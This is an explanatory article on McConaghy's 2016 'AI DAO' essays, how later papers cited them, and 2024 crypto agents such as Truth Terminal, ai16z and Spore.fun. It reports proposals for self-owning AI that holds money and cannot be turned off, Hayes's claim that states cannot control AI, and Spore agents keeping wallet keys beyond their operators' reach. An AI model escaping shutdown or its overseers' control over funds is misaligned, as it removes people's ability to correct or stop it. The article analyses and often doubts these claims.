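# Trent McConaghy's AI DAO idea and its influence on the discussion of crypto AI agents

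## What is an AI DAO, and what did McConaghy claim for it?

An AI DAO combines artificial intelligence with a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a body that keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain. Trent McConaghy, an AI researcher turned blockchain founder, proposed the idea under that name in two essays in 2016. He argued that such an AI could hold money, earn more and escape human control. The idea became topical again in 2024, when developers released many AI agents with crypto wallets and tokens.

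The term "AI DAO" covers two different things. In an AI-assisted DAO, people own the organization and AI helps them vote, manage or advise. A self-owning AI controls its own treasury, and nobody can switch it off. McConaghy moves between the two, sometimes within a page.

McConaghy came to blockchains from chip design. CoinDesk's *Trent McConaghy*, a biography for a 2025 conference, dates the start of his AI research to 1997, at Canada's defence department. He then co-founded two companies that applied AI to designing computer chips. Synopsys bought the first, ADA, and Siemens bought the other, Solido, whose software Nvidia and TSMC use. In 2013 he began work on ascribe, which recorded ownership of digital art on the Bitcoin blockchain. Its purpose, according to a profile by XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, was to help creators get paid. Ocean Protocol, a network for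 sharing and selling data for AI, followed in 2017. (ascribe turns up again below, as a working part of his main example.)

### Wallets, contracts and The DAO

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, so no single computer can rewrite it or shut it down. A wallet is an account on that ledger. Whoever holds its private key, a long secret number, controls the funds. The ledger can't check whether the holder is a person, so a program with the key can spend the money too.

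A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written and can hold and send funds. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*, McConaghy contrasted it with Amazon's website. Amazon runs the site on its own servers and can shut it down, whereas a smart contract runs on a shared network with no single point of control. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, a contract has its own account but no private key, so its code alone determines when money leaves. McConaghy's argument relies most on this property, because it lets software hold funds that no person can sign for.

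A DAO is an organization that runs on smart contracts. Its members usually hold a digital token that gives them a say in decisions, according to *A workers’ inquiry in Decentralised Autonomous Organisations* (Mannan, 2026). Some early writers counted Bitcoin as the first DAO, according to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, an article in the Internet Policy Review, but the term now means an organization that people build on top of an existing blockchain. McConaghy kept the wider sense, telling Rutt that Bitcoin is a DAO and that DAOs are a new form of life, an idea he credited to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Someone who thinks of a DAO as an organism that is hard to kill will naturally ask what happens when it is given artificial intelligence.

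The closest example in 2016 was an investment fund confusingly named The DAO. It opened on Ethereum on 30 April 2016 and sold tokens for 28 days. According to JD Supra's *SEC Report on ICOs and Token Sales*, a summary of findings by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it sold about 1.15 billion tokens for about 12 million ether (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $150 million when the sale closed. Contractors would propose projects, volunteer curators would vet them, and token holders would vote on which to fund. Humans made the decisions and the code only executed them, as *Reason* pointed out, though some people at the time loosely described it as a company run by robots.

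The fund never got started. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and moved out 3.6 million ether, about a third of the total. In July most of the Ethereum community adopted a changed version of the blockchain that let investors recover their money.

### Three places to put the AI

The first of McConaghy's two essays is titled "AI DAOs, and Three Paths to Get There", according to *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, an article from Aragon, a company that makes software for DAOs. *AI DAOs Part I II*, a page of excerpts from both essays, broadly defines an AI DAO as either "a DAO that uses AI technology" or AI technology that runs on a decentralized network. Taken literally, the first half of this definition would include a fund whose members ask a chatbot to summarize proposals. McConaghy had more than that in mind, and he sorted the possibilities by where the AI sits in relation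 to the smart contract.

In **AI at the edges**, the contract stays the same and bots replace the voters. McConaghy thought this was the simplest way to begin, and that The DAO was the simplest place to do it. A token holder hands control of their tokens to another smart contract "running something AI-like". For each proposal, that bot decides whether to count toward the quorum (the minimum turnout for a valid vote), whether to vote yes or no, and whether to split, which in The DAO meant leaving with one's share of the money.

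The bot could start out ridiculously simple, in his words. The first version votes yes on every proposal. The second votes at random, using the hashes of earlier blocks (short fingerprints of the ledger's past entries) as its source of randomness. The third is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted facts about a proposal and votes yes if the sum passes a threshold. The most advanced version is a recurrent neural network, which takes in new information, updates an internal state and decides based on both.

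The linear classifier is easy to work through. The numbers here are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose the bot looks at three facts about a proposal and computes:

score = 1.0 × (projects the contractor has delivered) − 0.5 × (percentage of the fund requested) − 0.4 × (years until payback)

The bot votes yes if the score is above 1.0. Suppose a contractor with three delivered projects asks for 2% of the fund, or $3 million out of $150 million, and promises payback in a year and a half. The score is 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the bot votes yes. If the same contractor asks for 6%, or $9 million, on the same terms, the score falls to 3.0 − 3.0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and the bot votes no. The vote switches at 2.8% of the fund, about $4.2 million. The rule would move millions of dollars using a single line of arithmetic, whose weights a person could choose by hand or a program could learn from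 the holder's past votes.

McConaghy argued that token holders would let a bot vote for them because they are busy. They neglect to vote, and proposals stall for lack of a quorum, while a bot never forgets. If every holder in The DAO handed over their vote, he wrote in a passage that Aragon quotes, there would be "$150M under management by AI, that you can't turn off".

If the bot's contract lets a holder take the tokens back, the fund is an AI-assisted DAO with convenient voting. If it doesn't, nobody can recall the bots, and the fund starts to resemble a self-owning AI, although its tokens once belonged to people and its bots may be no more sophisticated than the formula above.

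**AI at the center** puts the AI into the contract that holds the treasury, so that its output moves the money without a vote. The program runs in a feedback loop in which it takes inputs, updates its state, acts, and pays to keep itself running. Aragon imagines a more limited version, in which a software plugin lets an AI trade with the treasury up to a certain dollar value. A bigger trade automatically triggers a vote, and the members can revoke the plugin's permission if they prefer another trading strategy. People are still in charge in this version, so putting the AI at the center does not by itself determine who owns the result.

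**Swarm intelligence** uses many simple agents and no clever component. Complex behavior emerges from the agents' numbers and connections, as it does with ants or bees. In Aragon's example from finance, one agent checks live prices, another swaps currencies, another writes proposals for DAOs, and another searches for the best returns. Though of little use individually, together they act as an asset manager for DAOs.

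### Three starting points, and ArtDAO

McConaghy has another list of three, which is easy to confuse with the designs because the first essay's title speaks of "paths". This list is about what a builder has at the outset:

- A DAO already exists, and someone adds AI to it. The voting bots in The DAO are this case.
- An AI already exists, and someone gives it a DAO's ability to hold and spend money.
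- A software service exists, of the kind that customers rent over the web. Someone turns it into a DAO and adds AI.

By 2018, the list of starting points in circulation also included a physical service such as Uber. A builder can combine any starting point with any design. For example, someone who begins with an existing DAO might add AI at the edges, as voters, or at the center, as treasurer.

ArtDAO, his most detailed example, starts from an AI. Programs that generated images already existed in 2016, and the recipe in *AI DAOs Part I II* wraps one of them in a business:

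1. An AI art engine generates a new image. McConaghy suggested deep neural networks, or genetic programming, which breeds programs by selection and mutation.
2. ArtDAO claims authorship by using ascribe to put a time-stamped record on the blockchain.
3. It creates a limited number of editions of the image, much as a printmaker does with an etching.
4. It posts the editions for sale, either on an ordinary marketplace such as Getty or on a decentralized one such as OpenBazaar.
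5. A buyer pays in cryptocurrency. The money goes to ArtDAO, and the rights to display and resell the edition go to the buyer.
6. ArtDAO keeps the proceeds and starts again from the first step.

The recipe required no technical breakthrough, which seems to be why McConaghy chose it. Every part was already on sale or being built, one of them at his own company. He recognized that generating images on Ethereum itself would cost too much, so he let ArtDAO rent computing and storage, either from Amazon or from decentralized suppliers such as Golem for processing and Filecoin for storage. The choice of supplier matters for the stronger claim, because Amazon can close an account. To keep running, ArtDAO also has to sell its pictures for more than it spends on making and listing them.

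McConaghy's idea left questions about copyright and tax unresolved. An AI could not hold a copyright because it is not human, but he noted that the European Parliament was considering a proposal to treat robots as "electronic persons". He thought tax was a harder problem. A successful ArtDAO would owe a lot of sales tax and income tax, but it is unclear how a government would tax an organization that keeps all its proceeds and pays no human. He thought this might push governments into recognizing AIs as people who can own copyrights and pay taxes. The problem would grow as AI DAOs began to produce logos, music, 3D designs or whole films, all of which he thought possible.

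Another version of ArtDAO begins, as The DAO did, with a public token sale. Buyers get shares, and ArtDAO makes decisions using prediction markets, an arrangement called futarchy. People propose image-generating algorithms, and traders bet in a separate market for each one on how much ArtDAO would earn in two months' time if it adopted that algorithm. If the bets imply 40 ether for one algorithm and 25 for another (again, made-up numbers), ArtDAO adopts the first and closes the market for the second. The market for the adopted algorithm stays open as an ordinary bet on future sales. Outsiders then run the algorithm for a reward, through a scheme called TrueBit that checks their work. If the ether runs out, ArtDAO "dies" unless someone revives it.

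The two versions make similar pictures, but the token-sale version has shareholders, while the six-step version has none and accumulates its money. The token-sale version also relies on human judgment when choosing its algorithm.

### From a DAO that uses AI to an AI that owns itself

McConaghy argued that a DAO would make AI more powerful by giving it money. An AI agent could do well in a game like Minecraft, he wrote, but its gains stayed in the game. A DAO would give it access to real-world resources and a way to amass more. In return, the AI would give the DAO autonomous decision-making, since DAOs had a treasury and rules but still relied on people to make decisions. He called the potential impact of combining the two "multiplicative".

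From there he drew two predictions. The first was that an AI DAO might amass tremendous wealth and do what it wants, with humans unable to control it once it was running. The second was that "The first AI billionaire is coming." Aragon also reads him as arguing that DAOs could help AI to "wake up", meaning become sentient. That is a much bigger claim than the one about money, and the rest of his argument does not need it, because a program that voted by weighted sum could be impossible to turn off even if it were not aware of anything.

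In 2016, then, loss of control was something that could happen to an AI DAO. In his later essay "Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence" it became part of what the term means. There an AI DAO is "AI that owns itself, that you can't turn off". Under the earlier definition, a fund with a voting assistant counts. Under the later one it does not, and neither does the ArtDAO with shareholders. He took the stronger sense on the road as well: the abstract of a 2017 talk, PyVideo's *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, offers "AI that can own itself" as an application that seems "almost unreasonable", next to mundane ones like audit trails for AI models. (The billionaire had by then shrunk to "the first AI millionaires".)

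The later work also says more about how an AI would come to own itself. McConaghy's slides, *Towards Sovereign General Intelligences*, start with bots that people already run on Predictoor, a market where forecasters stake money on their predictions. At first the bot's owner keeps the winnings. Next the bot's code moves from the owner's computer into a smart contract. Then the owner drops out and the agent keeps the money, which McConaghy calls "true economic agency". Swarms of such "sovereign agents" come after that, and then trucks, wind farms and forests that own themselves. The decisive change is legal and financial, since the bot need not be any smarter to trade for itself than to trade for its owner.

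By this stage he presented self-owning machines as a source of hope as well as fear. In the text that appears in P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0*, a self-driving car that owns itself earns fares, pays for fuel and maintenance, and sends the profit to a fund that gives every person a basic income. But in the same text he called AI DAOs "a double-edged sword" and described a future in which people unintentionally hand all their control to the bots.

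## Who cites the 2016 essays, and for what?

Among the known citations of McConaghy's essays, the most substantial comes from Aragon, the DAO software company, whose article on AI DAOs appeared in 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The article sets out six ways to combine AI with DAOs, ordered roughly from the near future to the distant one:

1. AI assistants help members write, summarize and moderate.
2. AI votes on behalf of token holders.
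3. AI works directly with the contracts that run the DAO, including its treasury.
4. Many simple AIs form a swarm, within one DAO or between several.
5. DAOs govern AI models as a public good.
6. The AI is itself the DAO and owns the treasury.

Items 2 to 4 are McConaghy's three designs, and item 6 is his self-owning AI. Aragon credits him by name for the voting bots and the swarms, and for item 6 it quotes a prediction by McConaghy and his team at Ocean Protocol: "We might have a future where humans own nothing". It doesn't credit him for the AI at the center, although the label is his. The influence is documented, since most of Aragon's list comes from the 2016 essays.

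Aragon also changed the ideas it borrowed. One of its bots votes only for proposals that have met a procedural requirement, such as a seven-day delay. Another votes against any proposal to issue more tokens, which would dilute existing holders. Both are simpler than McConaghy's linear classifier, and a cautious member might well prefer them for that reason. Aragon also extended the swarm to relations between organizations. If a climate DAO considers a proposal about the Amazon, an AI agent could comment and vote on behalf of a second DAO that exists to protect the rainforest. DAO members use the term metagovernance for one DAO taking part in another's decisions.

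In item 5, Aragon reversed McConaghy's warning about losing control, arguing that DAOs could make AI safer because people in many countries could jointly govern an open model instead of leaving it to one company or government. One interviewee conceded that building AI is very expensive and that DAOs might take a long time to catch up. Aragon doesn't explain how a DAO of people would restrain an AI that has its own DAO, even though the two ideas are consecutive items on its list.

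The article ends by inviting readers to build an AI DAO with Aragon's software, so the company had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic about the idea. The article is good evidence that McConaghy's designs were still circulating among DAO builders seven years later, but much weaker evidence that anyone was building them.

### Six reference lists

Without a dated citation count from an index such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, the next best evidence is the reference lists of later works on the same subject. A hand check of six of them gives this record:

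- Ly and Shojaei (2024), in *Autonomous Building Cyber-Physical Systems Using Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, cite the first of the two essays as the source of the idea of using AI in DAO governance.
- Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026), in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, cite the same essay as one of four sources for the claim that AI improves coordination in decentralized organizations.
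- Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey with more than 700 references, cite McConaghy once, for a 2022 book chapter about Ocean Protocol.
- Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, do not cite him.
- Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, who plan a DAO in which AI makes every decision, have 13 references and none to him.
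- *A Survey of Blockchain, Artificial Intelligence, and Edge Computing for Web 3.0* (2023) has 204 references and none to him.

Two of the six works cite the essay, but the fraction means very little. The papers by Ly and Shojaei and by Ballandies and colleagues are on the list because they cite it, so a random sample would probably give a lower figure. The two works about agents that hold crypto are not independent of each other, because Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, co-wrote one and co-edited the other. Reference lists also leave out podcasts, social media and conference talks, where a lot of the discussion about crypto takes place. This sample is more useful for finding out what people cite McConaghy for than how many do.

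One sentence in the Web 3.0 survey closely resembles McConaghy's line "AI gets its missing link: resources; DAO gets its missing link: autonomous decision-making". The survey's source for it, reference 186, is a 2022 article by Haque and Hossain about a system of direct government that uses AI and blockchain. McConaghy's idea may have reached the survey second-hand, but it is also simple enough that somebody else could have had it.

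### Citations for AI that helps people

Ly and Shojaei give McConaghy the clearest academic credit, naming him as the person who proposed combining AI with DAOs for decentralized governance. They built an AI-assisted DAO to manage a building. Visitors reserve rooms and pay in ether, the DAO uses its income to cover expenses, and members vote on decisions about the building. An assistant based on a large language model adjusts lighting and air conditioning and helps members with votes and payments. They tested a prototype in a real building, in six scenarios that ranged from managing revenue to controlling appliances.

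The assistant cannot spend anything by itself. Ly and Shojaei kept private keys out of it for security, so a person has to sign every transaction. The paper that credits McConaghy most directly therefore describes a system without the ability his stronger argument depends on. Ly and Shojaei consider manual signing a limitation and hope that later systems will automate it safely.

Their review of earlier work also describes an organization that looks a lot like ArtDAO. In 2019 Yadlapalli and colleagues presented a self-governing organization that supports itself by selling digital art generated by a neural network. Ly and Shojaei credit McConaghy with the general idea a paragraph earlier, but they don't connect his art-selling example with this one. They also cite a list of AI DAO uses by the blogger Tatiana Revoredo, which includes swarm intelligence for metagovernance, the same pairing that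 Aragon made. This suggests that the designs may have spread from blog post to blog post, with later posts no longer crediting McConaghy, though the resemblance alone can't prove it.

Ballandies and colleagues cite the essay in passing, in a single sentence with three other sources: a 2019 academic paper on DAOs, a 2024 blog post by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and Aragon's article. Since Aragon took most of its list from McConaghy, two of the four sources overlap heavily. They then give examples, mostly of how AI can make members' work easier, such as sorting and summarizing proposals, recommending how to vote, managing treasury funds and flagging a proposal whose code doesn't match its description.

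Ballandies and colleagues trace the "self-owning house" to a 2021 paper by Hunhevicz and colleagues about no1s1, a prototype of a space that a DAO runs. Ly and Shojaei cite the same prototype for self-governing space. Both papers cite the 2016 essay, but for its more radical half, the idea of property that owns itself, they cite the work on no1s1 instead.

Ballandies and colleagues also want people to keep the ability to "pull the plug" on automated systems, although they admit it is unclear how to guarantee this in practice. This position is almost the opposite of an AI DAO as McConaghy later defined it. They did not misread him, because they cite only the 2016 essay, which predates the stricter definition.

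### The same design without the citation

The closest match to McConaghy's AI at the center is a plan by Jansen and Verdot, who do not mention him, to automate a DAO in three steps. First, members score each proposal against weighted criteria instead of voting yes or no. Next, AI agents, each simulating the outlook of one group of stakeholders, produce the scores, and people make the final decision. In the last step, the agents' combined score is the decision, and nobody reviews it. Jansen and Verdot attribute the vision of a fully AI-driven DAO to "some blockchain thinkers" and cite a blog post of their own.

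The scoring was tested on 102 past PowerDAO decisions with three OpenAI models. GPT-4-mini matched the members' decisions on 66.7% of the proposals, GPT-5-mini on 54.9% and GPT-5 on about 52%. The stronger models matched less often because they rejected more proposals that the members had approved.

PowerDAO approved 70 of the 102 proposals, so McConaghy's crudest bot, which votes yes on everything, would have agreed with the members 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the three models. Jansen and Verdot argue that GPT-5's caution could be useful, since wrongly approving a proposal may be much worse than wrongly rejecting one. When they give a wrong approval ten times the penalty of a wrong rejection, GPT-5's total penalty is 76, against 214 for GPT-4-mini. But a bot that always votes no would do better than both, with a penalty of 70. Matching past votes is a poor test of judgment,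 since the members may have been wrong, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the models were ready to replace the voters.

The available evidence suggests that Jansen and Verdot arrived at the same idea as McConaghy from a different source. They started with a method for recording design decisions that dates from 1991, and took their weighted criteria from it. They may have read McConaghy and forgotten, or never have come across him.

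### Agents that nobody can stop

In this small sample, the papers about AI with its own money don't cite McConaghy more than the papers about voting assistants do, even though AI with its own money was his most striking claim. Marino and Juels warn that there may be "no way in principle" to identify or disable an agent with crypto. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of merging AI agents with decentralization and cryptocurrency. McConaghy's essays describe a very similar AI that you can't turn off, but neither paper cites them.

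The references in Marino and Juels point to other origins. One is AI safety research, including work on why a system with almost any goal might seek money and tests of whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Another is Juels's own research. In 2016, the year of the AI DAO essays, he and two colleagues published a study of criminal smart contracts, programs that could pay for crimes without anyone having to trust anyone else. Because he was already studying contracts that nobody can stop, he did not need McConaghy's essays to worry about what an AI might do with them.

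Allen and colleagues clearly knew of McConaghy, since they cite his chapter on Ocean Protocol. For them he is a source on data markets.

In this sample, academic authors who cite the 2016 essay mostly want AI to help people run an organization, while those who worry about AI that runs itself do not cite it. Aragon is an exception because it cites McConaghy on both subjects. Jansen and Verdot and the Web 3.0 survey discuss AI in DAOs without citing him. Search terms may partly explain this pattern. A researcher who searches for work on AI and DAOs will find an essay with "AI DAOs" in its title, while a security researcher is more likely to search for agents, wallets and smart contracts. The clearest link between the 2016 essays and self-owning agents is McConaghy's own later work, such as his slides about trading bots that end up keeping their winnings.

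### Older and parallel versions

McConaghy had predecessors, which makes it harder to trace later versions of the idea back to him. In 2014, Buterin described a DAO as something that lives on the internet and exists autonomously, but has to hire people for tasks "that the automaton itself cannot do". The investor Jesse Walden quotes this definition in *DAOs 2.0*, along with a shorter one, "Automation at the center, humans at the edges". McConaghy's names for his designs match this division between center and edges. His AI at the edges replaces Buterin's humans, and his AI at the center makes the automaton more intelligent.

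Walden complains that the DAOs of 2020 to 2022 did not fit the definition and were more like co-ops, with humans at the center. McConaghy had already noticed in 2016 that actual DAOs lacked the autonomy Buterin had included in the definition.

The idea of software that earns money to cover its own costs is older than Ethereum. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell had sketched StorJ, a program that would sell file storage for bitcoin and use the income to rent its own servers. In 2013 Mike Hearn, another Bitcoin developer, gave a talk about driverless taxis that own themselves, an example McConaghy later used too. The software in both proposals needed little intelligence, but it did need a way to hold money without a bank account, which Bitcoin had just provided.

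McConaghy took the idea of the DAO as a form of life from Ralph Merkle's 2016 paper "DAOs, Democracy and Governance". Merkle called Bitcoin the first example, one that survives because it can pay people to keep it running. Terra0, an art project about a forest that owns itself, also published a white paper in 2016. Ly and Shojaei list that paper along with McConaghy's "Nature 2.0". McConaghy's later slides also feature forests that own themselves, so terra0 may have influenced him.

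In July 2023 Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, made another case for AI DAOs in "Moai", an essay on BitMEX's website. He predicted that AIs would organize themselves as DAOs because DAOs rely on public blockchains rather than the state. He thought this structure would let AIs and humans work together, and that AI DAOs would raise money and eventually trade on decentralized exchanges, which match buyers and sellers through smart contracts. Investors would therefore have a large role, unlike in the basic version of ArtDAO, which has no investors.

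Hayes also reasons differently about governments. McConaghy thought that states might eventually recognize AIs as legal persons. The first in Hayes's series of proofs is that a state cannot control an AI because it cannot kill or meaningfully punish one. This is the weakest part of his argument, because although a state may not be able to punish a program, it can arrest the person who runs it, seize the computer or order a hosting company to close the account. Hayes's conclusion holds only for an AI that doesn't depend on such a person or company.

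## How much autonomy did the crypto agents of 2024 have?

The crypto agents that became famous in 2024 depended on people and companies to varying degrees. A crypto AI agent is an AI system, now usually built on a large language model, that acts through crypto wallets, tokens or smart contracts. People called these agents autonomous, which could mean anything from writing their own jokes to holding their own money. It is easier to ask who held an agent's private keys, who chose its actions, where its money came from, who owned that money, and who could switch the agent off.

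### Truth Terminal and its editor

Truth Terminal, the agent that set off the wave, began as an art project with no connection to crypto. In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, set two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talking to each other endlessly and published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the models produced a joke religion around "goatse", an old and obscene internet meme. Ayrey wrote a paper about the religion with Claude's help. He then trained Truth Terminal, a version of Meta's Llama, on material from these experiments and connected it to an X account in June.

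The bot's personality was partly an accident. According to the journalist Blake Dodge in *Slop World*, Ayrey had wanted a copy of himself, but a coding error filled the training data with things he had said that Claude refused to go along with. He got a crude, attention-seeking, teenage version of himself. The bot's fixations therefore came from a skewed sample of his own messages.

The model types commands into a simulated computer terminal, and one of these commands posts a message to X. *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*, an online post that traces the story through old tweets, describes this as autonomous posting. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode from their venture capital firm, likewise describe the bot as autonomous and say it generates its content independently.

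Ayrey's own description is more modest. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said, "I select branches on this". The model can continue a text in many ways, and he picks the interesting continuations for it to build on. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline from October 2024, adds that Ayrey approved the posts before they went out. That is compatible with his statement in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* that the bot wrote all its tweets itself, since he acted as its editor.

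An editor can have a lot of influence without writing anything. Suppose the model offers four continuations and Ayrey picks one, five times in a row. (These numbers are invented, since he hasn't published his routine.) He has then chosen one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible texts, all written by the model. It would be hard to tell from the finished post how much of its direction came from the model and how much from him.

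Even without any keys, a program has some effect on the world if its output reliably gets a person to do things. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him through its humor to act on its behalf, and that he wasn't sure whether "the agent" was the model, the bot or the ideas it spread. But the person can stop cooperating, and Ayrey sometimes did. He held back some of the bot's output, and he later built a filter to reduce the bot's exposure to people promoting tokens.

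### $50,000 and a token

In July 2024 Ayrey posted an image of the bot's output describing what it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, noticed it and began negotiating with the bot in public. The bot's posts included requests for money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin, with no conditions.

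The reconstruction reports that the bitcoin went to Ayrey's wallet, so strictly speaking Andreessen gave it to Ayrey. Blockworks also suspected that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, because hundreds of other people were trying to get its attention. This is only a guess, but the selection process would have made that easy.

The famous token came three months later. The reconstruction gives the sequence almost to the minute:

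1. On 10 October, at 10:11 pm, the bot posted about a fictional species called Goatseus Maximus.
2. At 11:17 pm a user on X replied with a link to a new memecoin of nearly the same name, with the ticker GOAT. Memecoins are tokens with no business behind them, and the website pump.fun lets anyone create one.
3. At 1:16 am Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy some.
4. At 1:28 am the bot posted its endorsement.

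The Information gives a different account of the third step, reporting that the bot promoted the coin without any prompting from Ayrey. The reconstruction is more convincing here because it gives a time for his question, twelve minutes before the endorsement. Ayrey didn't dictate the answer, and in July the bot had already mentioned launching a cryptocurrency among its plans. But the endorsement, its most consequential post, was a reply to a question from Ayrey, who also approved its posts.

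Neither Ayrey nor the bot created GOAT. Andreessen said he had no part in it and owned none, according to *Truth Terminal*, a guide on Solana Compass, a site about the blockchain where GOAT trades.

The endorsement worked very well as advertising. GOAT passed $500 million in market value within ten days and later peaked at about $1.3 billion. The reconstruction's conclusion that AI can successfully manipulate markets seems too strong for this case, because the buyers knew they were buying a joke and a human had approved the advertisement. Even so, text from a language model moved a great deal of other people's money. By 5 June 2026, GOAT's market value had fallen to $13.53 million (Sanders, 2026, *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Hits 24 Hour Trading Volume of $6.26 Million*), about 99% below its peak.

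### What was in the wallet

Truth Terminal became known as the first AI millionaire, but the billion-dollar figure was the market value of the GOAT token, not the bot's own wealth. Market value is a token's price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, and other people owned nearly all of the GOAT tokens. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reports that GOAT was worth almost $300 million in the same week that the bot's wallet held a little over $500,000.

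The bot received its GOAT as gifts. A user on X had prompted it to create a wallet, and other users started sending tokens there. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) found from the public ledger that the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT by 15 October 2024, worth about $635,000. Ayrey said he held another 1.25 million, also gifts. Their combined 3.18 million fits Blockworks' estimate that the two owned about 0.3% of the supply, if there were roughly a billion GOAT. At the token's peak, the bot's 1.93 million would have been worth about $2.5 million, or one five-hundredth of the headline figure.

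The wallet kept growing because people who made new memecoins sent some to the bot to promote them, hoping that the publicity would raise the price. By January 2025 it held more than 500 kinds of token with a paper value of $43 million, according to Vasileva in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. More than $25 million of that was in a single token, BORI. Vasileva points out that the people behind the bot could not sell such holdings quickly without wrecking the projects that issued them, so nobody could have sold the tokens for the full $43 million.

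The money came from one investor's grant and from donors who mostly wanted attention in return, rather than from trading or from selling a product as McConaghy's ArtDAO does.

### Who could spend it

In October 2024 Ayrey managed the bot's wallet himself. He promised to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them, and to hand the wallet to a trust or something similar. Later that month attackers took over his personal X account and used it to promote a fake token, making about $600,000 before its price collapsed. They did not get into the bot's account or wallets, but the attack showed how much the bot depended on Ayrey's own security.

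On 27 November Ayrey moved the funds to a multisig wallet, which requires several people to approve a payment. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* (2024) describes the keyholders as spread around the world and reports that Ayrey ruled out any trades until he had published rules for the wallet. The move removed a single point of failure but did not make the bot more independent, because payments now needed approval from several people instead of one.

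In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property, with a council of people to act for it. He compared the arrangement to guardianship or conservatorship, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus*, and called it a short-term solution. The comparison fits, because a guardian manages property for someone who cannot legally do it alone. The arrangement also had a tax motive, as lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on their paper value. McConaghy had worried about how a government would tax an AI with no human owner, but the practical problem here was that Ayrey might owe the tax.

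The foundation's first big transaction shows who was making the decisions. Fartcoin, another token inspired by the bot's output, made up a large part of the wallet. An anonymous buyer offered to take some of it privately, and Ayrey and a finance committee accepted, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. On 21 January about 15 million Fartcoin changed hands, worth roughly $20 million at that week's market price. The buyer agreed not to dump the tokens, and part of the proceeds went into more GOAT. (The precautions only went so far. After Ayrey announced the sale, Fartcoin fell by more than 16% in a day and GOAT rose by about as much.)

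Dodge reports that the bot has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, but it can't make the payment itself. Ayrey can also turn it off. An AI DAO was supposed to be protected against shutdown, but the bot, as Solana Compass notes, doesn't run on a blockchain and has no smart contract. The project's long-term aim is legal personhood for the bot, but its official wiki still listed even the "legal container" as unfinished when the guide appeared.

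### ai16z, an investment fund with an AI manager

ai16z was closer to what McConaghy had described, because it was a DAO from the start. The developer Shaw Walters launched it in October 2024 as a parody of Andreessen's firm, which is known as a16z. Investors bought tokens in a fund, and an AI character called Marc AIndreessen was to manage the money.

Members recommended tokens to the AI in a chat room. For each tip, the system recorded what would have happened if it had bought the token, and used the results to give each member a trust score. Later tips counted for more if they came from members with good records or a larger stake in the fund. Suppose one member's past tips would have gained 20% on average and another's would have lost 30%. If they now disagree about a token, the AI should give more weight to the first member's advice. Scoring members this way makes flattery and repetition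 less useful, but a good record over a few weeks of a rising market may be just luck. A member could also build up a good score honestly and then use it to promote a token of their own.

The design gave the AI the central role, but in late 2024 people kept control of the fund. The developers were still testing the trading system, largely with simulated purchases.

The price of ai16z's token rose before the fund had shown results. At one point the market valued the token at about $800 million, while the fund managed about $21 million, so $1,000 of the token corresponded to about $26 of the fund's assets. The assets would have had to grow by 50% a year for nine years to match that valuation. Even the $21 million was a generous figure, because much of it consisted of tokens that other projects had donated, which had the same resale problem as those in Truth Terminal's wallet.

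Buyers may have been paying for a connection to Eliza rather than for the fund. Eliza, which Walters and his colleagues had also released, is free software for building AI agents that can post online and use crypto wallets, and many of the agents in the wave ran on it. But free software does not automatically earn money for holders of a token with a related name. In January 2025 the project renamed itself ElizaOS after Andreessen Horowitz asked it to drop the old name, and late that year it began to exchange the old tokens for new ones. By then the software had replaced the AI-run fund as the project's main attraction.

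### Spore.fun, where the agents held the keys

Spore.fun, which started in December 2024, was the only one of the four projects designed to keep people from controlling its agents' money. The agents used the Eliza software and ran in trusted execution environments (TEEs), isolated areas of a processor that can hold a key the machine's operator cannot read. Each agent reportedly kept its own wallet key there. If the TEE was secure, even the people who had set up the agent could not move its funds.

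The project was an experiment in evolution. Each agent launched a memecoin and had to support itself from it. If the token did well, the agent could create a successor with somewhat different traits, and if it failed, the agent was supposed to shut down. In a 2025 case study of the experiment, *Spore in the Wild*, Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong asked whether a population of programs would keep producing novelty if it lived among real people and markets, since earlier simulations of artificial life had tended to produce a burst of novelty and then stall.

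The agents launched tokens, posted on social media and produced offspring, but people wrote the rules for reproduction and bought the tokens. Agents in this environment succeeded by attracting speculators, whether or not they were good at anything else.

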